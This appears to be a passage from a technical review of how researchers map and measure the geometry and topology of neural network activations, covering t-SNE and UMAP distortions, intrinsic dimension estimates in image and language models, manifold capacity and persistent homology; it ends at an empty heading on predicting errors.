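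One discovery from the atlas led to a direct test. To compare grey whales with great white sharks, the researchers arranged activations from left to right by how much each favoured one class over the other, and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. One generated image resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classification changed to "great white shark". They then tried dozens of patches suggested by such comparisons, with 1,000 images for each class, and about two in five images changed to the intended class. As a control, they used patches of random noise to check whether merely covering part of the animal had the same effect. This evidence doesn't depend on the map's accuracy, because the patches were tested on the network itself.

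Researchers now make similar maps for language models. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. UMAP produced large clusters for broad topics, while t-SNE emphasised smaller clusters, such as those for individual countries. The PCA map was blurred because its first two directions captured less than 7% of the variance.

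*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) maps the activations of GPT-2 and LLaMa. In the middle layers, the outputs of attention components, which move information between tokens, lay apart from those of the components that process each token separately. GPT-2's vectors for token position formed a helix. The paper also measures the lengths of the activations directly and reports that the first token's activations were far longer than the rest. A few such outliers can hide the structure among the other points on a map.

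### How a map can mislead

UMAP can distort data that is already flat. Damrich and Hamprecht gave it 1,000 points spread evenly over a thick ring in the plane and started it from the correct layout. UMAP kept the hole but squeezed the ring almost to a line, so a thin curve on a UMAP map may be a broad band in the data.

Maps can also split a continuous shape into pieces. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) applied UMAP to a Swiss roll. Some settings for the number of neighbours produced separate islands, and none recovered the flat sheet. Maps can show false loops too. A helix seen end-on looks like a circle, although the curve never returns to its starting point. Plotting more pairs of PCA directions helps reveal this.

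Gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map are a poor guide to the gaps in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the fact that adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. This multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/(2σᵢ²)), which cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. If we add 100 to the squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Points in different clusters were three times as far apart as points in the same cluster and are now only 4% farther apart, but the map is the same.

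Adding a constant in this way is equivalent to moving each point the same distance along its own new axis, which is roughly what independent noise in many dimensions does. The property can therefore help t-SNE reveal clusters that such noise obscures, but a reader cannot tell from the map how distinct the clusters were in the data.

Small changes to the data can also have large effects on the map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the centre, which destroyed the two clusters on the t-SNE map. With this many dimensions, the points of a cluster lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from its centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. They also tested language-model activations for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 specially placed points halved a standard measure of how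 well the map separated the topics. The measure did not get worse when they added 1,100 distant outliers, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the existing clusters.

Some distortion is unavoidable with any algorithm. Suppose a map must place neighbours less than a distance *r* apart and all other pairs at least *r* apart. In a plane, a point can then have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of each other, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from that point. In 100 dimensions it can have at least 200, one in each direction along every axis. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for nearly all possible neighbour graphs on *n* points, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to log *n*, even if the rule allows some overlap. A particular dataset may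 be easier to map, as with points from a flat sheet, which fit on a plane without loss.

### The elephant dispute

Biologists use these maps heavily to study gene activity in single cells, and Chari and Pachter measured how much the maps distort such data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average mismatch, measured as one minus the share of the combined list that appears in both, was consistently above 0.7, which means that fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same on average. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the original ones.

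They also state that preserving all distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches a standard formula, 8 ln(n)/ε² with ε = 0.2, which gives a number of dimensions that is enough for any dataset of n points. Data with a simple shape can need far fewer.

Chari and Pachter trained an autoencoder to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that maps like those made by t-SNE and UMAP are counterproductive even for exploring data.

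Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these figures but objected that they measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. On the same data, a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map predicted its type with more than 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for the elephant-shaped map and for PCA. However, every map kept fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured maps that form clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

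This is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP keep real groups together, but it doesn't show that every island on a map is a real group, and the work of Bergam and colleagues gives reason to doubt that. Both sides advise against calculating anything from positions on a two-dimensional map, but they disagree about whether a map is a good source of hypotheses. Lause and colleagues think it is, provided that researchers then check each hypothesis in the high-dimensional data, and de Bodt and colleagues give the same advice. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists frequently use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to form them.

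### Testing what a map suggests

The right test depends on the claim. To check that a cluster is real, researchers can compare distances within and between groups in the original activation space, preferably on new inputs. For Olah's translation network, they would check whether sentences that share a first word are closer together in that space than sentences that share other words. To check that a loop is real, they can apply persistent homology to the original activations. To show that the network uses a feature, they need to change the input or the activation and observe the output, as in the baseball example.

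The successful test with baseball patches is evidence that InceptionV1 relies on some of the same features for baseballs and sharks. It doesn't establish that neighbouring images elsewhere in the atlas are close in activation space, or that smooth paths across the atlas correspond to curves in that space.

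## What can be measured about the shape of representations?

A two-dimensional map of activations has to distort most of the distances between them. Researchers can avoid this by calculating properties of the shape directly from distances in the full space. They most often estimate intrinsic dimension, but they also measure how easily flat boundaries can separate the classes and test whether the points could have come from a manifold.

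### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced an estimator called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. (Researchers can also estimate dimension from a trained diffusion model, a kind of image generator, but most work on activations uses neighbour distances.)

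Suppose points lie scattered evenly over a *d*-dimensional manifold. Pick one, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. A small ball on the manifold has a volume proportional to its radius to the power *d*. For a given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, 1/mᵈ. If μ = r₂/r₁, then

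P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

The density of the points has cancelled out, so it only has to be roughly constant as far as the second neighbour. In one dimension, half of all ratios are above 2. In ten dimensions half are above 1.07, and in a hundred dimensions half are above 1.007. The value of *d* that makes *N* observed ratios most probable is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

For example, if five points have the ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the logarithms add up to 1.64 and the estimate is 5/1.64, or about 3. If the ratios are 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.10, the logarithms add up to 0.203 and the estimate is about 25.

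Facco and colleagues discard the largest tenth of the ratios and fit a straight line to the rest to find *d*. With 2,500 points, they got 2.01 for a Swiss roll and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many outlying points, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. When Facco and colleagues added faint noise in 20 directions to a flat sheet, samples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. In larger samples the neighbours were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours. Its estimator, Gride, lets researchers look for a range of scales over which the dimension is stable.

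### The hunchback in image networks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and estimated each category's dimension at a series of layers. The estimate typically rose in the early layers and then fell, which they call a hunchback profile. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, roughly 20% to 40% of the way through the network.

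They then estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images of all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 to about 25, in layers of 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new images, and the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94. Among the ResNets it was 0.99, though there were only five of them.

Training produces this profile. In a VGG network with random weights, the estimated dimension stayed almost flat from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. It fitted the training set perfectly, but the dimension of its representations grew in the second half of the network, whereas it fell when the same network was trained on the correct labels.

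PCA gives much higher estimates of dimension than TwoNN. In the last hidden layer of the network VGG-16, it took about 200 PCA directions to account for 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on curved manifolds. Clustering could also produce this gap, because a thousand small, flat clusters can have a low dimension near each point and still need hundreds of directions to span their centres.

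The intrinsic dimension of the last layer therefore predicts accuracy well across these networks, but it doesn't explain accuracy, because classes with low intrinsic dimension can still be impossible to separate linearly. For example, a circle drawn around a point has an intrinsic dimension of only 1, but no line in the plane can separate the circle from the point.

### A high-dimensional phase in language models

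The estimated dimension also peaks in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Valeriani and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. The estimated dimension rose in the first layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and then stayed roughly level or formed a second, shallower peak. They found that the activations best reflected the meaning of the data after the first peak, where the dimension was low.

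Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about language. They studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and applied Gride to the last token's activations, the only ones that can carry information about the whole sequence. The dimension was in the tens in most layers. In four models, it began to peak at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

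The dimension stayed low throughout when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and it had no peak in untrained models. To find out what the activations contained, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer. Probes for sentence length became less accurate from about the start of the peak onwards. Probes for swapped words, incoherent sentences, toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their results may disagree with those of Valeriani and colleagues partly because the earlier work averaged over all the tokens in a sequence and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours.

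An earlier peak also went with better prediction of the next token. The layer where the peak began had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the model's average surprisal at the correct token. The correlation with the height of the peak was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant. Both figures come from 15 combinations of model and text, but only five models, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent cases would provide. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether changing a layer's dimension makes the model worse, and they leave that experiment to future work.

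Later studies found the peak again. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used TwoNN on sequences of 100 words and also found a second peak near the end in some models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six smaller models and found maximum dimensions of about 19 to 22 in all of them, although their layer widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), a language model's activations for image captions predicted human brain responses best in the layers after the high-dimensional phase.

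### Why the estimates are not literal counts

TwoNN and similar estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high. Suppose 10,000 points fill a cube of side 1, and each gets an equal share of the volume. Each share is a square of side 0.01 in two dimensions, but a cube of side 0.91 in 100 dimensions. A point's nearest neighbours are then about as far away as the whole cube is wide, and the density is not constant over that distance, although the method assumes it is. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, including the peaks of all their hunchback-shaped curves.

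*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proved that the error is not consistent across layers, so even comparisons between layers are unreliable. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz, which means that they never stretch a distance by more than some fixed factor *L*. Such a layer sends everything within *r* of an input to within *Lr* of the corresponding output. If the share of the data within *r* of the input shrinks like rᵈ as *r* approaches zero, the share around the output cannot shrink any faster, so the dimension there is at most *d*. The true dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next, although the estimates do.

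The discrepancy arises partly because estimates come from finite samples. If 1,000 points are spread over a strip 1 unit wide and 10,000 units long, a point's neighbours are typically several units away along the strip, so the points look like a line and the estimate is close to 1. If a layer squeezes the strip into a square, the estimate rises to 2, though the true dimension was 2 all along. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives this kind of stretching as an explanation for the early rise.

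An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues supports it. They added a large random brightness to each image of a handwritten digit, the same for every pixel. This can add at most one dimension to the data, but the input's estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3. The network trained on the altered digits had a hunchback profile, which the original network lacked.

In language models, Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to growing distances between points. From one early layer to the next, the distances to near and far neighbours increase by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If a typical point's neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, the estimated dimension is about 4. Adding 5 to both distances raises the estimate to about 21. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates rise and fall together with an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over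 directions. They propose reading the profile as a measure of that spread.

This changes what the peak means, but it doesn't invalidate Cheng and colleagues' results on probes and shuffled text. The spread of variance also may not be the full explanation for image networks. In VGG-16, the number of PCA directions needed to capture 90% of the variance had a similar profile before and after training, but the TwoNN profile changed completely.

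Different measures of dimension can also disagree. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues that relates nonlinear dimension to how the meanings of words combine, and linear dimension to more superficial properties of the text. According to the same paper, a measurement may also depend on the coordinates a network happens to use. In a ReLU network, for example, we can multiply one unit's output by 100 and divide the weights applied to it by 100. The network still computes the same function, but the distances between its activations change, and the estimated dimension can change too.

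### Manifold capacity

In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) developed a measure more directly connected to classification. Each class of input produces a cloud of activations in a layer, which the theory treats as a manifold. When every class is assigned at random to one of two groups, a flat boundary may separate the groups. The manifold capacity of a layer of *N* units is the largest number of classes per unit, P/N, for which such a boundary almost always exists.

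If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, suppose that every cloud extends without limit in *D* directions. The boundary must then run parallel to all of these directions. Together the clouds have *PD* of them, which leaves N − PD dimensions in which to separate *P* points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives

P/N = 2/(1 + 2D)

A layer of 1,000 units can therefore separate about 2,000 points, but only about 95 clouds of unlimited size with D = 10. The number for real clouds falls between these two.

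Chung and colleagues use anchor points, one for each cloud, which fix the position of the boundary with the widest margin. A cloud's anchor point moves as the other clouds change orientation, and the spread of its positions defines the cloud's effective radius and dimension. The capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) explains that the capacity stays the same as long as the radius times the square root of the dimension does, so clouds with half the radius can have four times the dimension.

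This effective dimension can be much higher than the intrinsic dimension. If a whole loop lies on one side of a flat boundary, so does its convex hull, the solid formed by filling in between the loop's points. A loop that bends through 20 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its convex hull is a 20-dimensional solid that the boundary can't cross.

In 2020 Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to trained image networks and found that capacity increased through the layers as the clouds became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated. This is a measurable version of the untangling that Olah described in 2014. It also helps to explain accuracy, because the theory derives how separable the clouds are from their geometry. However, the derivation assumes that the clouds are randomly oriented, and Chung and colleagues caution that the theory may need to be extended for real data.

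More recent work tracks how the geometry changes during training. Theorists distinguish "lazy" learning, in which a network behaves like a fixed set of random features, from "rich" learning, in which it acquires features suited to the task. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le et al., 2025) found that the clouds untangle as a network learns features, and that changes in their geometry reveal stages and strategies of learning that the two categories miss. Since radius and dimension can compensate for each other, two networks can reach the same capacity in different ways, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them. But none of these measures identifies the features a network has learned or counts the holes in the clouds, as Betti numbers do.

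### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Researchers who estimate a shape's dimension assume that it has only one. Robinson and colleagues tested this assumption on token embeddings by looking for abrupt changes in how fast the number of nearby tokens grows with the radius. Suppose there are 10 tokens within a radius of 1, 40 within 2, and 160 within 4. Each doubling of the radius multiplies the count by 4, or 2², so the dimension is 2. If there are 1,280 tokens within a radius of 8, the last doubling multiplies the count by 8, or 2³, so the dimension jumps to 3.

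They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. A long noodle is a simple example: it is three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and one-dimensional at larger distances. In a fibre bundle, the dimension can fall but not rise as the radius grows.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the test rejected a manifold | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
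|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but a single such point is enough to rule out a smooth manifold of moderate curvature. The dimension also varied greatly from token to token. At small radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens had a dimension of 20 or less and another quarter had 531 or more, though the high values are rough because estimators work poorly in that range. The test rejected the fibre-bundle hypothesis less often, with no rejections in Pythia, one in Llemma, three in Mistral and 19 in GPT-2.

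Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some of the irregularities may occur because a token has multiple meanings, as with "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. They expect models to respond less stably to prompts containing these tokens, but leave experiments to future work.

The test checks whether a smooth shape is a good model of how the tokens are arranged. Passing it does not prove that the embeddings near a token form a manifold. Taken literally, the question of whether they do has a trivial answer. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is a finite set of points, so its dimension is zero, and so is that of the activations for any finite set of token sequences.

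### Pieces of different dimension

A stratified space is an alternative model whose dimension can vary. It consists of manifolds of different dimensions joined together. A figure eight, for example, consists of one crossing point and two open arcs. Mackey and colleagues show that the linear representation hypothesis implies a space of this kind. Suppose a layer stores three concepts as directions, and at most two are active at once. Texts with one active concept lie on one of three rays from the origin, and texts with two lie on one of three flat wedges between the rays. The wedges meet along the rays. With more concepts in three dimensions, the wedges would resemble the walls of a honeycomb.

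Images may also need to be described by several manifolds rather than one. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that different classes of image lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. The proof that dimension cannot rise applies to each manifold, but when Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of single ImageNet classes in a ResNet, the estimates still rose in the early layers.

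A single dimension estimate for a whole layer hides this variation. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies of language models still report one estimate per dataset or layer. It describes an alternative, estimating the dimension around each text separately.

Local estimates can also go wrong, because a point's nearest neighbours may belong to a different piece. Mackey and colleagues found this in a small network with 16 numbers per activation, which they trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a short list of mostly inactive features. The network used circles for the addition task and rays for the features. When the researchers estimated tangent spaces from neighbouring activations, points from other pieces distorted the results. They got much more accurate tangent spaces by calculating how the network transforms small changes to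 its input embeddings.

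## What has topological data analysis found in neural networks?

Topological data analysis (TDA) estimates how many pieces, loops and cavities a set of points has. It can therefore distinguish a loop from a line segment, which an estimate of intrinsic dimension cannot do because both have dimension 1. Researchers have applied TDA to image data and to the weights and activations of networks. Topological numbers take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret, so they are worth computing only if they explain or predict something that simpler statistics do not. In most of the comparisons researchers have made, the simpler statistic did about as well.

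### Twelve points on a circle

The main tool of TDA is persistent homology. Suppose we have twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and want to recover the loop from them. We draw a ball of radius *r* around each point and let *r* grow from zero. When two balls touch, we join their centres with an edge. When three points are all joined to one another, we fill in the triangle between them, and when four are, we fill in the tetrahedron. The points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra together form a Vietoris–Rips complex.

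| Radius *r* | New edges join | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 12 | 0 |
| 0.26 | neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | points two steps apart | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | points three steps apart | 1 | 1 |
| 0.87 | points four steps apart | 1 | 0 |

At 0.26 the edges close into a ring. The triangles that appear at 0.50 and 0.71 thicken the ring but leave a hole in the middle. At 0.87 the triangles reach across the centre and the hole disappears.

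A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point (birth, death), where birth is the radius at which the feature appears and death is the radius at which it disappears. The loop is at (0.26, 0.87). Eleven of the twelve original pieces are at (0, 0.26) because they merge with the twelfth at radius 0.26. The twelfth never disappears. Analysts usually treat long-lived features as part of the true shape and short-lived ones as noise.

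A computer counts the features with linear algebra. At r = 0.3 the complex has 12 points, 12 edges and no triangles. We can write the edges as the columns of a matrix ∂₁, with a 1 in the rows of each edge's two endpoints, and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A similar matrix ∂₂ lists the edges of each triangle. If nₖ is the number of points, edges or triangles for *k* = 0, 1 or 2, then

βₖ = nₖ − rank ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁

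Here ∂₁ has rank 11, while ∂₀ and ∂₂ have rank 0. So β₀ = 12 − 0 − 11 = 1 and β₁ = 12 − 11 − 0 = 1, which are the Betti numbers of a circle.

### Noise, distance and cost

Small errors in the points have little effect. If each of the twelve points moves by at most 0.05, the loop's birth and death also move by at most 0.05. A single extra point can have a much larger effect. If we add one at the centre of the circle, it joins all the others at r = 0.5, and the new triangles fill the hole, reducing the loop's lifetime from 0.61 to 0.24. Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, warns about such extra points, although removing outliers made little difference in the thesis's tests on image networks.

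The result also depends on how we measure distance. If a layer doubles every distance, every feature appears and disappears at twice the radius, so the Betti numbers at a fixed radius can differ even though the topology hasn't changed. A layer that stretches some regions and squeezes others causes a worse problem, because there may be no single radius that suits the whole shape.

Computation time also limits the method. A thousand points can form 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra, and we need the tetrahedra to count cavities. Software can often simplify the complex first, but the computation is still slow. Naitzat and colleagues took at most 10 minutes to train one of their small networks, but up to 30 minutes to compute a single Betti number for a layer of 50 units. Finding the right scale with persistent homology took more than 80 minutes, so they did it only once for each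 artificial dataset.

### The Klein bottle

The best-known result of TDA in this area concerns photographs. In 2008, Carlsson and colleagues studied high-contrast 3-by-3-pixel patches of natural images and found that the most common ones lie near a surface with the topology of a Klein bottle. We can make a Klein bottle by joining the two ends of a tube after reversing one of them, which in three dimensions forces the surface to pass through itself.

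A formula helps to explain where the reversal comes from. The brightness of these patches at position (x, y) is approximately

c(ax + by)² + d(ax + by)

where a² + b² = 1 and c² + d² = 1. The pair (a, b) sets the direction in which the brightness changes. The pair (c, d) sets the pattern, which is an edge between light and dark when c = 0 and a stripe through the middle when d = 0. Turning the direction by 180 degrees leaves a stripe unchanged but swaps the light and dark sides of an edge. After half a turn we therefore have the same family of patterns with the sign of *d* reversed, and this reversal makes the surface a Klein bottle where we might have expected a torus.

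With the arithmetic used above, the Klein bottle and the torus have the same Betti numbers, (1, 2, 1), so these numbers alone cannot tell them apart. Naitzat and colleagues say that the patches took many years to analyse and that the conclusion is still debated. Topology still showed how edges and stripes join up into a closed surface, which PCA would not.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson later looked for the same shapes in the weights of convolutional networks. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, and a three-by-three filter is also a list of nine numbers. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) summarize the results in their survey, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the first layer's filters formed shapes closely resembling those known from image patches. Networks trained on CIFAR-10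 gave mixed results. In VGG-16, a larger network trained on ImageNet, a circle was the dominant shape in every convolutional layer except the first and the thirteenth. The main circle in image patches consists of edges at every angle.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson also restricted networks' weights to shapes of this kind and found that the networks generalised better. This is one of the more useful results in the field, because a topological finding led to a change that improved the networks. However, engineers had long used filters that detect edges at many angles without relying on topology.

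These studies of weights used Mapper, which represents the shape of a dataset as a graph. Mapper gives each point a number, such as the length of its vector, and sorts the points into overlapping ranges of that number. It then clusters the points within each range, draws a node for each cluster, and links clusters that share points. *TopoAct* (2019) applied Mapper to activations. In one graph from InceptionV1, a branch split into one for animal legs and another for distorted faces. In BERT, an early language model, branches seemed to separate similar words by their meaning in context.

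Like the activation atlas, these graphs can suggest features to test, but they depend on choices such as the clustering method. The survey also describes a later attempt to build on this work by comparing layers numerically, using persistence diagrams. The measure failed some standard tests of whether it responds to changes that matter.

### Does the topology become simpler from layer to layer?

Naitzat and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments on this question. They built three artificial datasets, each with two classes and known Betti numbers. In the first, nine discs of one class sit in the holes of a larger disc. In the second, each of nine rings passes through a ring of the other class. In the third, each of nine spheres surrounds a ball of the other class and lies inside a larger sphere of that class. They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers and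 tanh, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, until the networks made no errors on the training data and had an error rate of about 0.01% on new points.

To compare layers whose activations were spaced at very different distances, they joined each activation to its nearest neighbours and measured distance as the number of steps along the resulting graph. They chose the number of neighbours and the scale so that the input's Betti numbers were correct, and kept the same settings for every layer. For the discs, they used 14 neighbours and a scale that linked any two points within two steps of each other.

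The Betti numbers fell in all three datasets. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they sometimes rose from one layer to the next. The linked rings were the hardest to simplify, and some of their loops survived many layers. Deep networks spread the changes over more layers, while shallow ones concentrated them in the final layers. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that depth helps for this reason, and that ReLU outperforms tanh because it can change topology.

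The tanh results raise a problem for this interpretation. Olah showed that a tanh layer with invertible weights preserves topology, so in exact arithmetic the Betti numbers shouldn't fall in the layers of equal width. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall to rounding, since a computer stores tanh of any large number as exactly 1. The layers may instead have moved separate pieces close enough together for the neighbour graph to join them, in which case the measurement detected a change in geometry rather than topology. The explanation for ReLU's advantage is also untested, because all the networks compared had nearly the same accuracy.

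Real data made the choice of scale harder, because nobody knew the right Betti numbers in advance. Naitzat and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits, after using PCA to reduce the images to 50 numbers. They added up the zeros' first three Betti numbers at three scales:

| Scale | Activation | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
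| 1.5 | tanh | 525 | 356 | 145 | 9 |
| 1.5 | ReLU | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | tanh | 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 2.5 | ReLU | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | tanh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3.5 | ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the smallest scale, both networks greatly simplify the data. At the largest scale, the zeros already form a single piece with no holes, so there is nothing to simplify. The tanh network leaves them with a more complicated shape.

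Other studies found a different pattern. According to Ballester and colleagues, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) trained 100 ReLU networks with 11 layers to perfect accuracy on artificial data. Their measure of topological complexity rose in the first layers and fell only in the last ones. In seven-layer networks that narrowed in the middle, complexity fell in the first layers and on average rose in the last. The measure gave more weight to longer-lived features and used straight-line distances, so the two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things.

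In *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, Shahidullah (2022) trained a small network to recognise points on a twisted torus. The early layers appeared to roughly preserve the topology, and deeper ones changed it. Similar features seemed to last longer with tanh than with ReLU, which agrees with the findings of Naitzat and colleagues. But the activations in the last hidden ReLU layer were too noisy for persistent homology, and Shahidullah calls the experiment preliminary.

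These results show that classifiers often merge or simplify the classes by their final layers, which we would expect of any network that assigns each class its own output. We learn less from them about how the network does this. If simpler topology made a network better, we would expect the topology of the last layer to predict performance. Akai and colleagues looked for this relationship in a 2021 study, cited in the survey, and did not find it.

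### Neural persistence

Researchers can also apply persistent homology to a network's weights, without running the network on any data. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, proposed a measure of this kind. It treats the units of two adjacent layers as points and the weights between them as links. All weights are first made positive and divided by the largest weight in the network. The units start out separate, and a threshold then falls from 1 to 0, adding each link when the threshold reaches its weight. Whenever a link of weight *w* joins two separate groups, it contributes a lifetime of 1 − w. Neural persistence combines these lifetimes:

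NP = (Σ (1 − w)ᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p is usually 2. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with weights 1.0 and 0.5 from the first input and 0.1 and 0.8 from the second. The links of weight 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 connect all four units, so the link of weight 0.1 adds no lifetime. The lifetimes are 1 minus each of the three larger weights, or 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so NP = √(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.54. The calculation is fast because it mainly involves sorting the weights. To compare networks, Rieck and colleagues rescale the value for each layer and take the average.

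On handwritten digits, Rieck and colleagues found higher neural persistence in networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation, two standard techniques for improving training. Engineers normally set aside some labelled data and stop training when performance on it no longer improves. Rieck and colleagues instead stopped when neural persistence no longer rose. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, their rule stopped training half an epoch earlier on average (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. They also tried a simpler rule based on the overall size of the weights, but it never stopped the training. They concluded that neural persistence captures information that the size of the weights does not.

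Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, shuffled the weights within each layer to test whether neural persistence measures the structure of a network's connections. Shuffling changes which units have strong links but keeps the same set of weights, so a measure of structure should change. In networks with no hidden layers, neural persistence changed by a large amount. In deeper networks, statistical tests usually detected a change in the first layer but none in any later layer.

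In the later layers, neural persistence depends almost entirely on how the sizes of the weights are distributed. Girrbach and colleagues found that it was roughly a linear function of the logarithm of the weights' variance. When they used the variance instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training, training ran two epochs longer on average and accuracy was slightly higher. The variance was also about as good as neural persistence at identifying networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation. Rieck and colleagues had been right to test a simpler statistic, but the one they chose did not work in cases where the variance does.

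Girrbach and colleagues also proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which follows paths through the whole network and depends less on the variance. It was no better as a stopping rule. A version that also uses activations was better at detecting corrupted images in some tests. It detected blacked-out pixels in batches of ten CIFAR-10 images 26% of the time, compared with 16% for an earlier topological method and 5% for a test on the network's output probabilities. But for Fashion-MNIST images with one kind of random noise, the test on output probabilities did better, at 5.8% against 4.1%.

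### Predicting errors and choosing layers

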